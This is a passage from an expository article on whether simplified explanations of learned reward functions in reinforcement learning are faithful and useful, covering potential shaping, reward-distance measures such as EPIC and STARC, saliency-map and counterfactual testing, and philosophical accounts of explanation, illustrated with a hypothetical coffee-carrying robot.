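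Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from behaviour and look for a simple reward that would produce it. They search all the rewards that would produce a given policy, including rewards that change over time, for one that changes as few times as possible. They also give an approximate method for finding a reward that needs few features. The simplest reward that fits an agent's behaviour might not be the one that trained it, so their approach is better suited to inferring what someone wants than to explaining a reward function we already have.

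### Errors that matter only in some environments

An error that shaping cannot remove may still be harmless. Suppose the learned reward for the chain is correct except that it gives 0.1 points for each step of waiting at A. No choice of potentials turns this reward into the original. But waiting forever gives a return of only 0.2, while going to the goal gives 0.5, so the best policy does not change.

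If a door between A and B opens on one attempt in ten, trying it until it opens is worth only about 0.09. An agent trained on the learned reward will therefore wait at A forever. With the correct reward, waiting is worth nothing, so the agent will keep trying the door.

Jenner and Gleave's method makes only changes that are safe in every environment, such as potential shaping, so it would keep the 0.1. They acknowledge that this is stricter than most uses require. If a robot will only work in one office, its owner can simplify the reward further, for example by moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S'-redistribution.

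Suppose the cup robot spills coffee one time in ten when it crosses a thick rug. With a penalty of 10 points per spill, it loses an average of one point per crossing. If we instead subtract one point for every crossing, whether or not the robot spills anything, all policies keep their ranking, and "avoid the rug" may be easier to understand. But if the owner buys a thinner rug on which the robot spills only one time in a hundred, the average penalty per crossing should fall to 0.1 points, while the simplified reward still subtracts one.

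Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies in a fixed environment the same way if and only if they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution. An explanation that preserves this ranking exactly can ignore these differences and no others. An explanation of the best policy alone could also ignore the 0.1 for waiting. But training often falls short of the best policy, so it may be wise to preserve the whole ranking, as Skalse and colleagues suggested in earlier work.

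### How much can a dropped term matter?

Most readable explanations leave out something that does affect the ranking. Let the full score of a path be R = S + T, where S is the simplified score and T is the term we drop. Suppose T varies by at most 1, meaning that its highest and lowest possible values are no more than 1 apart. If path X beats path Y by more than 1 on the simplified score, then

R(X) − R(Y) = (S(X) − S(Y)) + (T(X) − T(Y)) > 1 − 1 = 0

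so X also beats Y on the full score. Only paths whose simplified scores are within one point of each other can change places.

The cup robot's penalty of 0.1 per turn, for up to ten turns, meets this condition. Without it, path A scores −4 and path B scores −6. Turns can change this gap of 2 by at most 1, so A would score higher under the learned reward however many turns either path had. But a 5-metre path with nine turns scores higher than a 5.5-metre path with one turn if the penalty is left out (−5 against −5.5), and lower if it is included (−5.9 against −5.6).

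The same reasoning limits regret, which is the reward we lose by acting on the simplified version. The path with the best simplified score can be worse than another path only because of T, and by at most one point. The limit also holds for policies that involve chance, because averages of T can't differ by more than one point either.

Whether a term can be dropped depends on its full range rather than how much it usually varies, so a spill penalty is not safe to drop even if a careful robot rarely incurs it. We also have to add up the term over the whole course of behaviour. If the reward for each step varies by 0.01, the return with discount factor γ can vary by 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ = 0.99. Noise that looks small on a plot of individual steps can therefore affect the ranking of policies.

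Shaping makes the bound much too loose. In the chain, the potentials −2, −1 and 0 add between 0 and 1.5 points to a step but don't affect the ranking, so it makes sense to remove the shaping before applying the bound.

We can often leave out more if we only want to explain one choice. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes minimal sufficient explanations, each of which is the smallest set of reward components that gives one action a large enough advantage over another. The same idea works for the cup robot's paths. Under the intended reward, path B gains eight points over path A by avoiding the laptop and loses two because it is longer. Avoiding the laptop is enough to explain why B is better, since the two-point loss is too small to reverse the result. But the owner can't use this explanation to compare any other pair of paths.

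### Measuring the distance between rewards

The bound on dropped terms is useful only if we know what we dropped. To compare two neural networks, or a network and a short list of weights, we need to measure how different their rewards are. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because shaping and scaling can make equivalent rewards look very different.

Gleave and colleagues designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to ignore both. EPIC first puts each reward into a standard form:

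C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

Here E means an average over randomly chosen states S and S' and actions A. Suppose shaping raises the potential of s by 1. The reward for every move out of s falls by 1, and so does the average reward for leaving s. Subtracting that average cancels the change. The term that begins at s' cancels changes to the potential of s' in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of moves, because correlation ignores scale. The distance is

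D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

In one example, two rewards for a small grid are a distance of 0.27 apart even though they lead to the same best route when every move succeeds. The difference matters if the agent sometimes slips, because under one of the rewards it should then accept a penalty of 1 to stay away from a "cliff" with a penalty of 4. Watching trained agents in a grid where they never slip would not have revealed this difference.

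Gleave and colleagues prove that as the distance between two rewards shrinks to zero, so does the regret from optimising one instead of the other, provided the sample covers the moves that the best policies make. But their bound on the regret is too loose to be useful as a number. For a 10 by 10 grid with five actions, γ = 0.99 and a sample spread evenly over all conceivable moves, the bound can be 80 million times the distance multiplied by the typical size of the reward.

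Their experiments are a better reason to use EPIC. The table gives results from a maze, including distances from the true reward for three different samples of moves. Returns are calculated with the true reward, and closer to zero is better.

| Reward used in training | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
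| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Learned rewards with a small distance tended to have good returns, even after the researchers moved the wall in the maze. They built the Mirage reward to make the method fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except at one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more than the goal does. Random moves rarely reach that spot and the expert never needs to go near it, so only the mixture of the two exposed the fault. The surrogate model fitted to paths without spills had the same weakness.

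We can use EPIC to check whether a learned reward is correct only if we have the correct reward to compare it with. Researchers usually have one in a benchmark, but Jenner and Gleave note that reward learning is most useful when nobody does. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and putting more trust in a large group that agree. However, if all the lessons took place in rooms without laptops, the rewards could agree closely and all be wrong about laptops. An explanation that is itself a reward function, such as a list of weights, is easier to check because we can compare it with the learned reward it describes.

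EPIC's averages include moves that no agent could make, such as jumping across the room, and a learned reward may give these arbitrary values. Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), from 2022, uses a model of the environment to focus on moves that are closer to being possible. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) ignores S'-redistribution as well as shaping and scaling, so its distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in a particular environment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was about 0.78 for EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC.

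STARC estimates can be far off in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm task, a reward equivalent to the true one had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0. The opposite reward had a distance of 1.71, and the others fell between these two in the expected order. The estimates could therefore be used to rank the rewards, but not to show that any was equivalent to the true one.

Missing data is another problem. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10 by 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves, but an agent that can only step to neighbouring squares can make fewer than 400 of them. In a smaller example, they applied EPIC's standard form to many equivalent rewards. It correctly gave the same value each time when the sample included every move, but the values had a standard deviation of 7.4 when about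 77% of the moves were missing. Their own measure, SRRD, takes its averages from the kinds of moves that appear in the sample, and gave steadier results. SRRD still needs a reference reward to compare against. A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes distances of this kind as particularly suitable when the data include true rewards.

### Equivalent rewards can train differently

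Potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change how easily an agent finds that policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar studied this with agents that could see only the nearby squares of a 9 by 9 grid. In one task, the agent had to find the gap in a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ended the attempt. With the smaller of two fields of view, shaping based on the shortest safe route raised the average success rate over training from 44% to 79%. Shaping based on straight-line distance barely changed the success rate but raised the share of early attempts that ended in lava from 19% to 58%.

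They had predicted extra deaths because the potential must be zero wherever the task ends. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava raises the potential from negative to zero and earns about 0.5 points, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Over the whole attempt, an agent that dies gets no more from shaping than one that reaches the goal, and it misses the reward for the goal. But an agent early in training hasn't learned this yet.

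In an easier task with a wall instead of lava, three of the ten agents trained with shortest-route shaping never learned, while all ten without shaping did. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, and the cause is unknown. Changing the potentials so that agents lost points for standing still instead of gaining them did not solve the problem.

An explanation that leaves out shaping can therefore be correct about which policies a reward favours without showing why an agent in training keeps walking into lava. An engineer trying to fix the agent needs to see the full reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) looks for a reward that has the same best policies as the original and is sparse enough to read but informative enough to learn from. Another option is to train the agent on the shaped reward and show its owner the simpler version.

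## How can one test whether a simple explanation is true?

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the reward function it describes. A faithful explanation of a bad reward function shows what is wrong with it. Closely matching the reward function's scores is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful. The surrogate model discussed earlier matched them closely but wrongly implied that the cup robot avoids laptops.

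### When two features always go together

Suppose a reward depends on two features, a and b, each either 0 or 1. In all our data a and b are equal, and the reward is 2 when both are 1 and 0 when both are 0. The formulas 2a, 2b and a + b fit these data perfectly, as does any other weighted sum of a and b whose weights add up to 2. More data of the same kind cannot help us choose between them. But a single case with a = 1 and b = 0 separates the three formulas, because they predict 2, 0 and 1.

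If the reward might not be a weighted sum, we need to test another case. The formula 2ab also fits the data, and it gives the same answer as 2b when a = 1 and b = 0. When a = 0 and b = 1, however, 2ab gives 0 and 2b gives 2.

| Formula | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2b | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2ab | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The cup robot's surrogate went wrong in this way because someone was sitting at every laptop in the sample. Path A separates the features because it spends two seconds above an unattended laptop. The surrogate predicts a score of about −8 for this path, and the network gives −4.3.

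A learned reward can also depend on the wrong feature when features are correlated. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. A computer answered the comparisons using the true reward. The networks predicted the answers to new comparisons well, but agents trained with these networks as their reward performed badly.

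| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success rate with true reward | Success rate with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a low value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's position, instead of a short distance between them. Both values fall until the spoon reaches the mouth. After that, the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the person's head. The learned reward gave the badly behaved agent an average return of 277, compared with 124 for the agent trained on the true reward, so the problem was the learned reward, not the agent's training.

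The new comparisons came from the same kind of runs as the training data, so they rarely included a spoon behind someone's head. If an engineer had explained this network as "reward for bringing the spoon close to the mouth", that explanation would have passed the same test.

### From saliency map to hypothesis

Michaud and colleagues believed their 2020 experiments were the first to apply methods for interpreting neural networks to reward functions. They first mapped which parts of an image affect the reward. A gradient saliency map shows ∂R/∂x for each pixel x, which is how much the reward R would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. An occlusion map shows how much the reward changes when each region of the image is blurred in turn. Blurring works better when the objects that matter cover many pixels, as they do in Atari games.

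The researchers trained their networks on the correct reward for each move of an expert agent. These rewards should be easier to learn from than people's judgments, which are noisy and often biased. The networks still learned some surprising rules.

One network learned the reward for a small grid world with a goal in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent gets 1 point when it moves onto the goal, covering it, and 0 otherwise. The network's input was an image from before each move and another from after it. The correct rule needs both, because the first image shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent is covering it. But the saliency maps showed that the network's reward depended almost entirely on the second image.

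Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if not. In training there was only one goal, and it disappeared from view exactly when the agent covered it. So "the agent has reached a goal" and "no goal is visible" always had the same value, like features a and b.

To separate them, the researchers made counterfactual inputs, which are images designed to test how the network would respond to situations that may never occur naturally.

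| Image after the move | Correct reward | Reward predicted by the guess | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | 0 | Large negative number |

The first two results are strong evidence for the guess. The third shows that the guess was not exactly right, since it predicted a reward of 0. Perhaps each visible goal lowers the reward. But no training image contained more than one goal, so the network's output for an image full of them may not reflect any clear rule.

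The Atari experiments followed the same pattern. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, the occlusion maps mostly highlighted the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they highlighted the score display. Both games show a score, but Seaquest updates it when the player earns a point, while Breakout updates it one step later. The Seaquest network could therefore predict the reward by checking whether the score had changed, without being able to read the digits.

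To test this, the researchers removed the score from both games and ran the networks again. The Breakout network's rewards stayed the same, but the Seaquest network's rewards became much noisier.

### Why a map is not enough

The maps helped the researchers decide what to test, but the evidence came from changing the images and the games. Researchers have often skipped that step. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims were backed by more direct experiments.

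Atrey and colleagues tested some claims of this kind. They studied policies, not rewards, but the reasoning is the same. One popular belief was that Breakout agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps do highlight the tunnel. If the belief were true, moving the tunnel should move the highlight with it. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the strength of the highlight depended on where the tunnel was.

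In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the score display. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, such as holding it fixed or resetting it to zero every few steps. Each change made the agent do worse, some more than others, but the maps looked much the same each time. A map can therefore highlight something that affects an agent without showing how it does so.

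A saliency map can also make an important feature look minor. The robot arm that was supposed to reach a target learned to fold up and spin. Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward rose only slightly with the speed of the joints, but the arm could gain a large total reward from this by spinning very fast. A feature's importance depends on its weight multiplied by its full range, and the same is true of a term we might leave out of an explanation.

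Even a direct test can mislead if it changes too much. Atrey and colleagues recommend changing the state of the game instead of editing pixels, because edited images may show things that could never happen in the game, and a network's response to them may be meaningless. They also warn against changing more than the tester intended. If the cup robot's owner asks everyone to leave the office, the robot may take a new route simply because there is more space. A better test is to score the same path over the same laptop twice, once with the laptop's user present and once without.

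### A faulty reward can still train a good agent

After finding that the grid reward depended on visible goals, Michaud and colleagues tested the learned reward in a grid that always had goals in both corners. It was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. These values were wrong, but they were still higher for reaching a goal than for not reaching one, and agents trained on them did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the correct reward.

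The Atari results were less clear. The table shows the returns of trained agents, measured by the true reward.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout, score removed | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the score lowered the return from the learned Seaquest reward by 24%. But it also lowered the return from the learned Breakout reward by 37%, even though that reward hadn't changed. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the score. One could not tell from these returns alone which learned reward depended on the score display.

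Michaud and colleagues conclude that their methods can detect when a reward's values will change, but not whether the change will affect behaviour. Saliency maps treat all changes in value as equally important, but scaling and potential shaping can change the values a lot without affecting the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the values very little and still make an agent pursue the wrong state.

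This suggests testing an explanation on choices as well as on individual values. We can take two paths with the same start, end and number of steps, so that shaping cannot affect the comparison, and check whether the explanation correctly predicts which one gets the higher return from the learned reward.

It would still be unwise to ignore the fault in the grid reward. Michaud and colleagues imagine a grid containing an object that removes every goal when the agent reaches it. The learned reward would encourage the agent to go straight to this object, though the agent would earn nothing under the true reward. They did not build this environment, but the network had already rewarded an image with no goals, so it would reward this result too. The fault matters only if the agent could ever meet such an object.

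### Can a simplified model hide the fault?

The grid world illustrates why Michaud and colleagues object to simplified models. Suppose we fit a surrogate to the learned reward using a single feature, whether the agent has reached a goal. It would fit ordinary moves almost perfectly, and we would conclude that the network had learned the correct reward.

This is a serious objection to judging a surrogate by its average error, because a learned reward is most likely to be wrong in situations that were rare or absent in its training data. A surrogate fitted to similar data can miss what the reward does there, just as the cup robot's surrogate missed the penalty for spills.

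Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found this problem in small language models. They trained the models to complete sequences of brackets, then simplified the internal numbers that determine which earlier brackets a model uses. A version that kept only four dimensions of these numbers made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but differed considerably on new ones, which the original handled almost perfectly. Another simplified version did slightly better than the original when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. A simplified model can therefore make the original look worse or better than it is.

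We can test a surrogate on inputs outside the data used to fit it. It predicts a score for any input whose features we can measure, and we can always run the network on the same input to get the network's score. In the grid with no goals, the "goal reached" surrogate predicts 0 and the network outputs about 1, so this one image is enough to reject the surrogate.

Direct inspection of the network also produces a simplified model of it, in this case the rule "0 if a goal is visible, otherwise 1". The image with many goals showed that this rule was inaccurate. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods are not guaranteed to reveal problems and could give engineers a false sense of security.

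In both approaches, the explanation must pass tests that could prove it wrong. The reply is a convincing defence of simplified models only if someone thinks of the right test. The saliency map pointed to removing the goal as a test, which a surrogate that uses only "goal reached" does not, and this is a good reason to use both methods.

### Where to look for unusual cases

*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how AI systems change during training, recommends testing an interpretation in new conditions that preserve the proposed mechanism but break any competing shortcuts. For the cup robot, this means keeping the laptops and moving the people.

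An agent trained on the learned reward is another source of unusual cases, because it will learn to pursue whatever that reward overvalues. Tien and colleagues found that training pushed their agents into situations unlike those in the comparison data. They also used EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions, to compare learned rewards with the true reward. Rewards learned from noisy answers looked closer to the true reward than those learned from noise-free answers on the data used to learn them, but were farther from it on the behaviour of the trained agents.

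The same could happen to a surrogate, so we should measure its error on the trained agent's paths as well as on the original sample. The largest error matters as much as the average, because the agent may seek out a single situation that the surrogate badly overvalues.

A computer can also search for cases that distinguish between rival explanations. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of search to learn people's preferences. It keeps a range of possible weights for a linear reward, picks several very different sets, and works out the best path under each. It then chooses two of these paths and asks a person which they prefer, picking the pair for which the answer is expected to narrow the range most. It also changes the environment, for example by moving objects on a table or replacing grass with gravel, to find a setting where the answer would be more informative.

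We could test an explanation by searching for a situation where candidate sets of feature weights disagree, then checking the reward network's output instead of asking a person. If one set penalises time above laptops and another penalises only time near people, the search should find an office with unattended laptops. But like other methods that start from a list of features, it would miss a score display that nobody had thought to include.

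### Explaining a reward with pairs of trajectories

Michaud and colleagues made their counterfactual inputs by hand, which takes time and requires a hypothesis to test. Wehner and colleagues generate counterfactuals automatically. Each explanation shows two short trajectories with their average rewards, one from a path that the trained agent took and the other an alternative. The agent could really follow either trajectory, so this method avoids the problem of impossible images.

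There are too many possible alternatives to show them all, so Wehner and colleagues took six criteria for a good counterfactual from earlier research on explanations and adapted them to trajectories.

| Criterion | What the method prefers |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two average rewards |
| Proximity | Trajectories with similar positions, actions and surroundings |
| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and directions of change that earlier examples have not covered |
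| State importance | A starting point where the agent strongly prefers some actions to others |
| Realisticness | An alternative with a high reward compared with the original, since a trained agent would be more likely to take it |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories, so that there is less to compare |

The method scales each criterion from 0 to 1 and takes their weighted sum. The criteria often conflict. For example, longer and less similar trajectories tend to have a larger difference in reward, which improves validity but worsens sparsity and proximity.

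The main search method is based on Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose moves. Starting from a state on the original path, it tries possible next actions, completes each alternative with random actions, and scores the resulting pair on the six criteria. After ten trials it chooses the action with the best estimated score, then repeats this for the next step. It does this from every state on the original path and keeps the best pair it finds. A simpler method makes three moves away from the original path and then lets the trained agent continue. The tree search found higher-scoring pairs but took about 15 seconds per pair, compared with 5 for the simpler method.

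These criteria do not directly favour pairs that separate rival explanations. If features a and b change together, two trajectories can differ greatly in reward without showing which feature caused the difference. Proximity and sparsity help by limiting how much changes. But if someone is sitting at every laptop in the office, no path takes the robot over an unattended one. To separate the two features, the owner would have to change the office as well as the path.

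### A computer standing in for a person

Wehner and colleagues tested their explanations on a neural network instead of people. They learned a reward from 1,000 demonstrations by an expert agent in a simulated burning building, where the agent rescues seven people and uses a fire extinguisher, and then generated explanations of that reward. The network received 46 features of each trajectory, such as the number of people saved and the average distance to the nearest person. It learned from 800 pairs of trajectories to predict the average reward for each trajectory and the difference between the two averages.

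On new pairs, the correlation between the network's predictions and the learned reward was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation in reward. The network learned most from pairs from the tree search and much less from random pairs. Validity was the criterion most closely associated with better learning, while sparsity made little difference.

The test shows that the pairs contain information about the reward that a learner can use for new cases, but not that people could extract it. Few people would study 800 examples, and nobody can keep track of 46 features at once. The network was also given the features, whereas a person watching the agent would have to notice that distance to the nearest person might matter. Wehner and colleagues caution that sparsity may be much more important for people than it was for the network.

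When the researchers used a linear model as the stand-in for a person, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and the simpler search method now produced better explanations than the tree search. If the best method depends on which model is learning, we can't assume that either ranking applies to people. The experiments also covered only one noisy learned reward in one environment. Wehner and colleagues call for a user study and for tests in more complex environments.

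Later work gives more reason to be cautious about such criteria. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations of computer predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They compared the ratings with seven automatic measures, including sparsity, proximity and diversity. The correlations were generally weak and varied between the three topics, and combining the measures did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings.

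This study used tables of facts instead of trajectories, and it had too few explanations to detect any but strong relationships. It also measured whether people found the explanations understandable and satisfying, not whether they could use them to predict anything. To find out whether people understand a reward, researchers would need to have them predict the reward for new trajectories, as Wehner and colleagues had the network do.

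Counterfactuals are now standard in research on explaining agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that let a user propose a different action and compare what follows with the agent's own behaviour. But according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have used counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning agents only in simple environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. For the reward models of language models, *RATE* (2024) and *RewardExplainer* (2026) make counterfactuals by rewriting text. In robotics, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) and *Asking Smarter Questions* tested explanations on people, but the explanations described features the robot needed to learn about, and the tests were mainly about whether the explanations helped people teach it.

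## When is a simplified explanation acceptable to its audience?

An explanation can be true and still be useless to the person who receives it. A printout of every number in the cup robot's reward network would be perfectly faithful, but the robot's owner could do nothing with it. "Avoid spills" is more useful because the owner already knows what a spill is. A short explanation usually works when its audience already understands the components it names, but it fails if it leaves out something the audience needs or if the audience and the robot use the same word for different things.

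### Length depends on vocabulary

Long explanations can overwhelm people, but how long an explanation must be depends on what the listener already knows. "Avoid spills" is two words. Someone who doesn't know the word "spill" also needs a 16-word definition, such as "liquid leaving a cup, except when a person drinks it or pours it out on purpose". A listener who doesn't know what "on purpose" means needs more. An engineer who has to define a spill in terms of a robot's sensor readings might need a page.

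We can make this exact by measuring the length of an explanation E relative to a vocabulary V, the set of words that the listener already understands:

length of E for V = words in E + words needed to define, using only V, the terms in E that are not in V

"Avoid spills" then has a length of 2 for the owner and 18 for someone who doesn't know the word "spills" and needs its 16-word definition. Each definition counts only once. A manual that mentions spills ten times uses 26 words for them if it defines the term once, and 160 if it writes out the definition every time, so a new term is worth teaching if it will come up more than once.

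If one listener needs a glossary to follow an explanation and another doesn't, the explanation's length for the two differs by at most the length of the glossary. Computer scientists have similarly shown that switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest program that produces some data by at most a fixed amount. A glossary adds little to a long manual but can make up almost all the length of a two-word explanation, so the shortest explanations depend most on who is listening.

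This measure is easy to cheat. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that one can always describe what a person values with a single feature, "goodness". That explanation is one familiar word, but nobody can say how much goodness a path contains without already knowing the reward function. So a listener understands a component only if they can look at a path and tell roughly how much of the component it contains. The owner can do this for metres and spills, but perhaps not for peak acceleration.

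### Different listeners ask different questions

Early formal theories defined an explanation by its contents. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) lists theories based on sentences and what follows from them, on probabilities, and on physical models of spacetime. In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that this approach was mistaken from the start, because an explanation answers a question, and the information being requested depends on the context.

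The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes a why-question as asking why one thing happened instead of certain alternatives, which van Fraassen calls the contrast class. The question also assumes a relevance relation, the kind of reason the questioner wants. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know why this one is warped and another isn't, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. They may want to know the cause, or the purpose the shape serves.

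A true explanation can answer one question well and another poorly. Suppose the cup robot's owner asks why it took path A, the short one over the laptop. If the owner is comparing A with path B, the answer is that A is two metres shorter and the reward function has no penalty for time above a laptop. If the owner is comparing A with an equally short path past somebody's desk, the answer is that the robot loses two points for each second close to a person. If the owner wants to know what in the robot's training led it to choose A over B, the answer is that all of its training took place in rooms without laptops.

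In the best-known objection, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation, so almost anything can explain anything. An astrologer could define a relation of "astral influence" and use the positions of the planets to explain when somebody died. Van Fraassen can reply that accepted scientific knowledge is part of the context and rules this out. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this reply relies mostly on current science to determine what counts as an explanation, and gives little help when scientists disagree about whether a theory explains something.

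We can judge explanations of a reward function more strictly, because we can test whether a proposed factor changes the score. For example, moving the planets doesn't change the score of path A, so we can reject an explanation of that score that cites their positions.

Van Fraassen also held that the direction of an explanation can depend on context. A tower's height explains the length of its shadow, but if someone built the tower to cast a shadow of that length, the shadow seems to explain the height. Critics reply that the builder's wish for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. The critics seem right, and the cup robot is a similar case. It takes short paths because it has a penalty on distance, and it has that penalty because people took short paths. This explanation isn't circular, because the people took their paths during the lessons, before the robot took any of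 its own.

Almost everyone can agree that an audience's interests determine which question to answer. People disagree about whether those interests also determine if an answer to that question explains anything. Explaining a reward requires only the first claim. The owner's interests determine whether we discuss laptops or people, but the weight on laptops is zero whoever asks, and an audience may well accept an explanation that it shouldn't.

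*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) quotes Miller's complaint that most work on explaining AI relies on researchers' intuition about what makes a good explanation, although philosophers and psychologists have studied the question for decades. In a review of that research, Miller emphasises that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that people giving explanations select one or two causes instead of listing them all.

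Chen, Li and colleagues treat explanation as a form of cooperation, which suggests how an explainer should select causes. In their model, the explainer estimates what the questioner believes, then changes those beliefs in whatever way will help the questioner most in future. The model can account for how people explain plans in a wide range of scenarios. By this standard, if an owner asks about the length of a path, the most helpful answer may be one about laptops.

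### Nothing false and nothing missing

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows two terms from logic, soundness and completeness, to describe how an explanation can fall short. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system ("the whole truth"). Designers can vary the two separately, as in these accounts of the cup robot's learned reward.

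| Account | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per metre, −2 per second close to a person, −10 per spill, −0.1 per turn | Yes | Yes |
| The same list without turns | Yes | No |
| −1 per metre, −1 per second near anything coffee could harm, −10 per spill, −0.1 per turn | No | Yes |
| −1.08 per metre, −1.95 per second close to a person | No | No |

The last row is the surrogate model fitted to four paths. Kulesza and colleagues reduced soundness in the same way. Their system recommended songs using 100 decision trees. For a less sound explanation, they fitted a single tree to the system's predictions and explained that tree instead. For the least sound, they used a tree with only one test. To reduce completeness, they left out information such as how certain the system was about each song. The study had only 17 participants, but it suggested that completeness matters more than soundness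 and that people lose trust in badly oversimplified explanations.

Adding the word "only" can turn an incomplete explanation into an unsound one. Suppose a robot loses points for distance, for being close to people, for spills and for turns. An explanation that lists the first three penalties is true but incomplete, and saying that the robot loses points only for those three is false. Many listeners will assume the list is complete even without the word "only".

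An unsound explanation can still be acceptable. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, which is false of every real gas, but the law still predicts pressure well under ordinary conditions. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they can help us understand something if they are true enough for the purpose. The surrogate in the last row of the table is also false, but it is true enough for someone estimating which of two dry journeys scores higher. Someone choosing a carpet would need a different explanation, because the surrogate leaves out spills.

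### What can an explainer leave out?

Three conditions identified so far might make a simplified explanation acceptable: the listener understands the components it names, the omissions don't matter for the listener's purpose, and the listener knows that something is missing.

A listener can understand every component of an explanation and still miss a fact they need. Suppose the owner hears that the robot loses one point per metre, two per second close to a person and ten per spill, understands all of it, and leaves a laptop open on the desk. Adding the penalty for turns would make the account complete in Kulesza's sense, since laptops play no part in the learned reward, yet the owner would still leave the laptop there. The owner needs to know that laptops have no weight, but an explainer who looks only at the reward has no reason to mention laptops over lamps or houseplants. We therefore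 have to judge omissions by what the listener wants to do and expects of the robot, which is also where research on model reconciliation begins.

An omission is harmless exactly when the listener would make every choice they face the same way with the full account. For example, leaving out turns is harmless to someone who only compares paths whose scores differ by more than a point.

Telling listeners that an explanation is incomplete can be useful even when they understand its components and the omissions are harmless for their current purpose, because they may later use it for another. A visitor who wants to know whether the robot will keep its distance doesn't need to know that the reward function also penalizes turns. But if the owner later sees the robot choose a slightly longer path with far fewer turns, the choice will look like a mistake under the simplified explanation. An owner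 who believes the explanation is complete may call for a repair or conclude that someone must have been standing near the shorter path. An owner who knows that a small term is missing will probably not be concerned.

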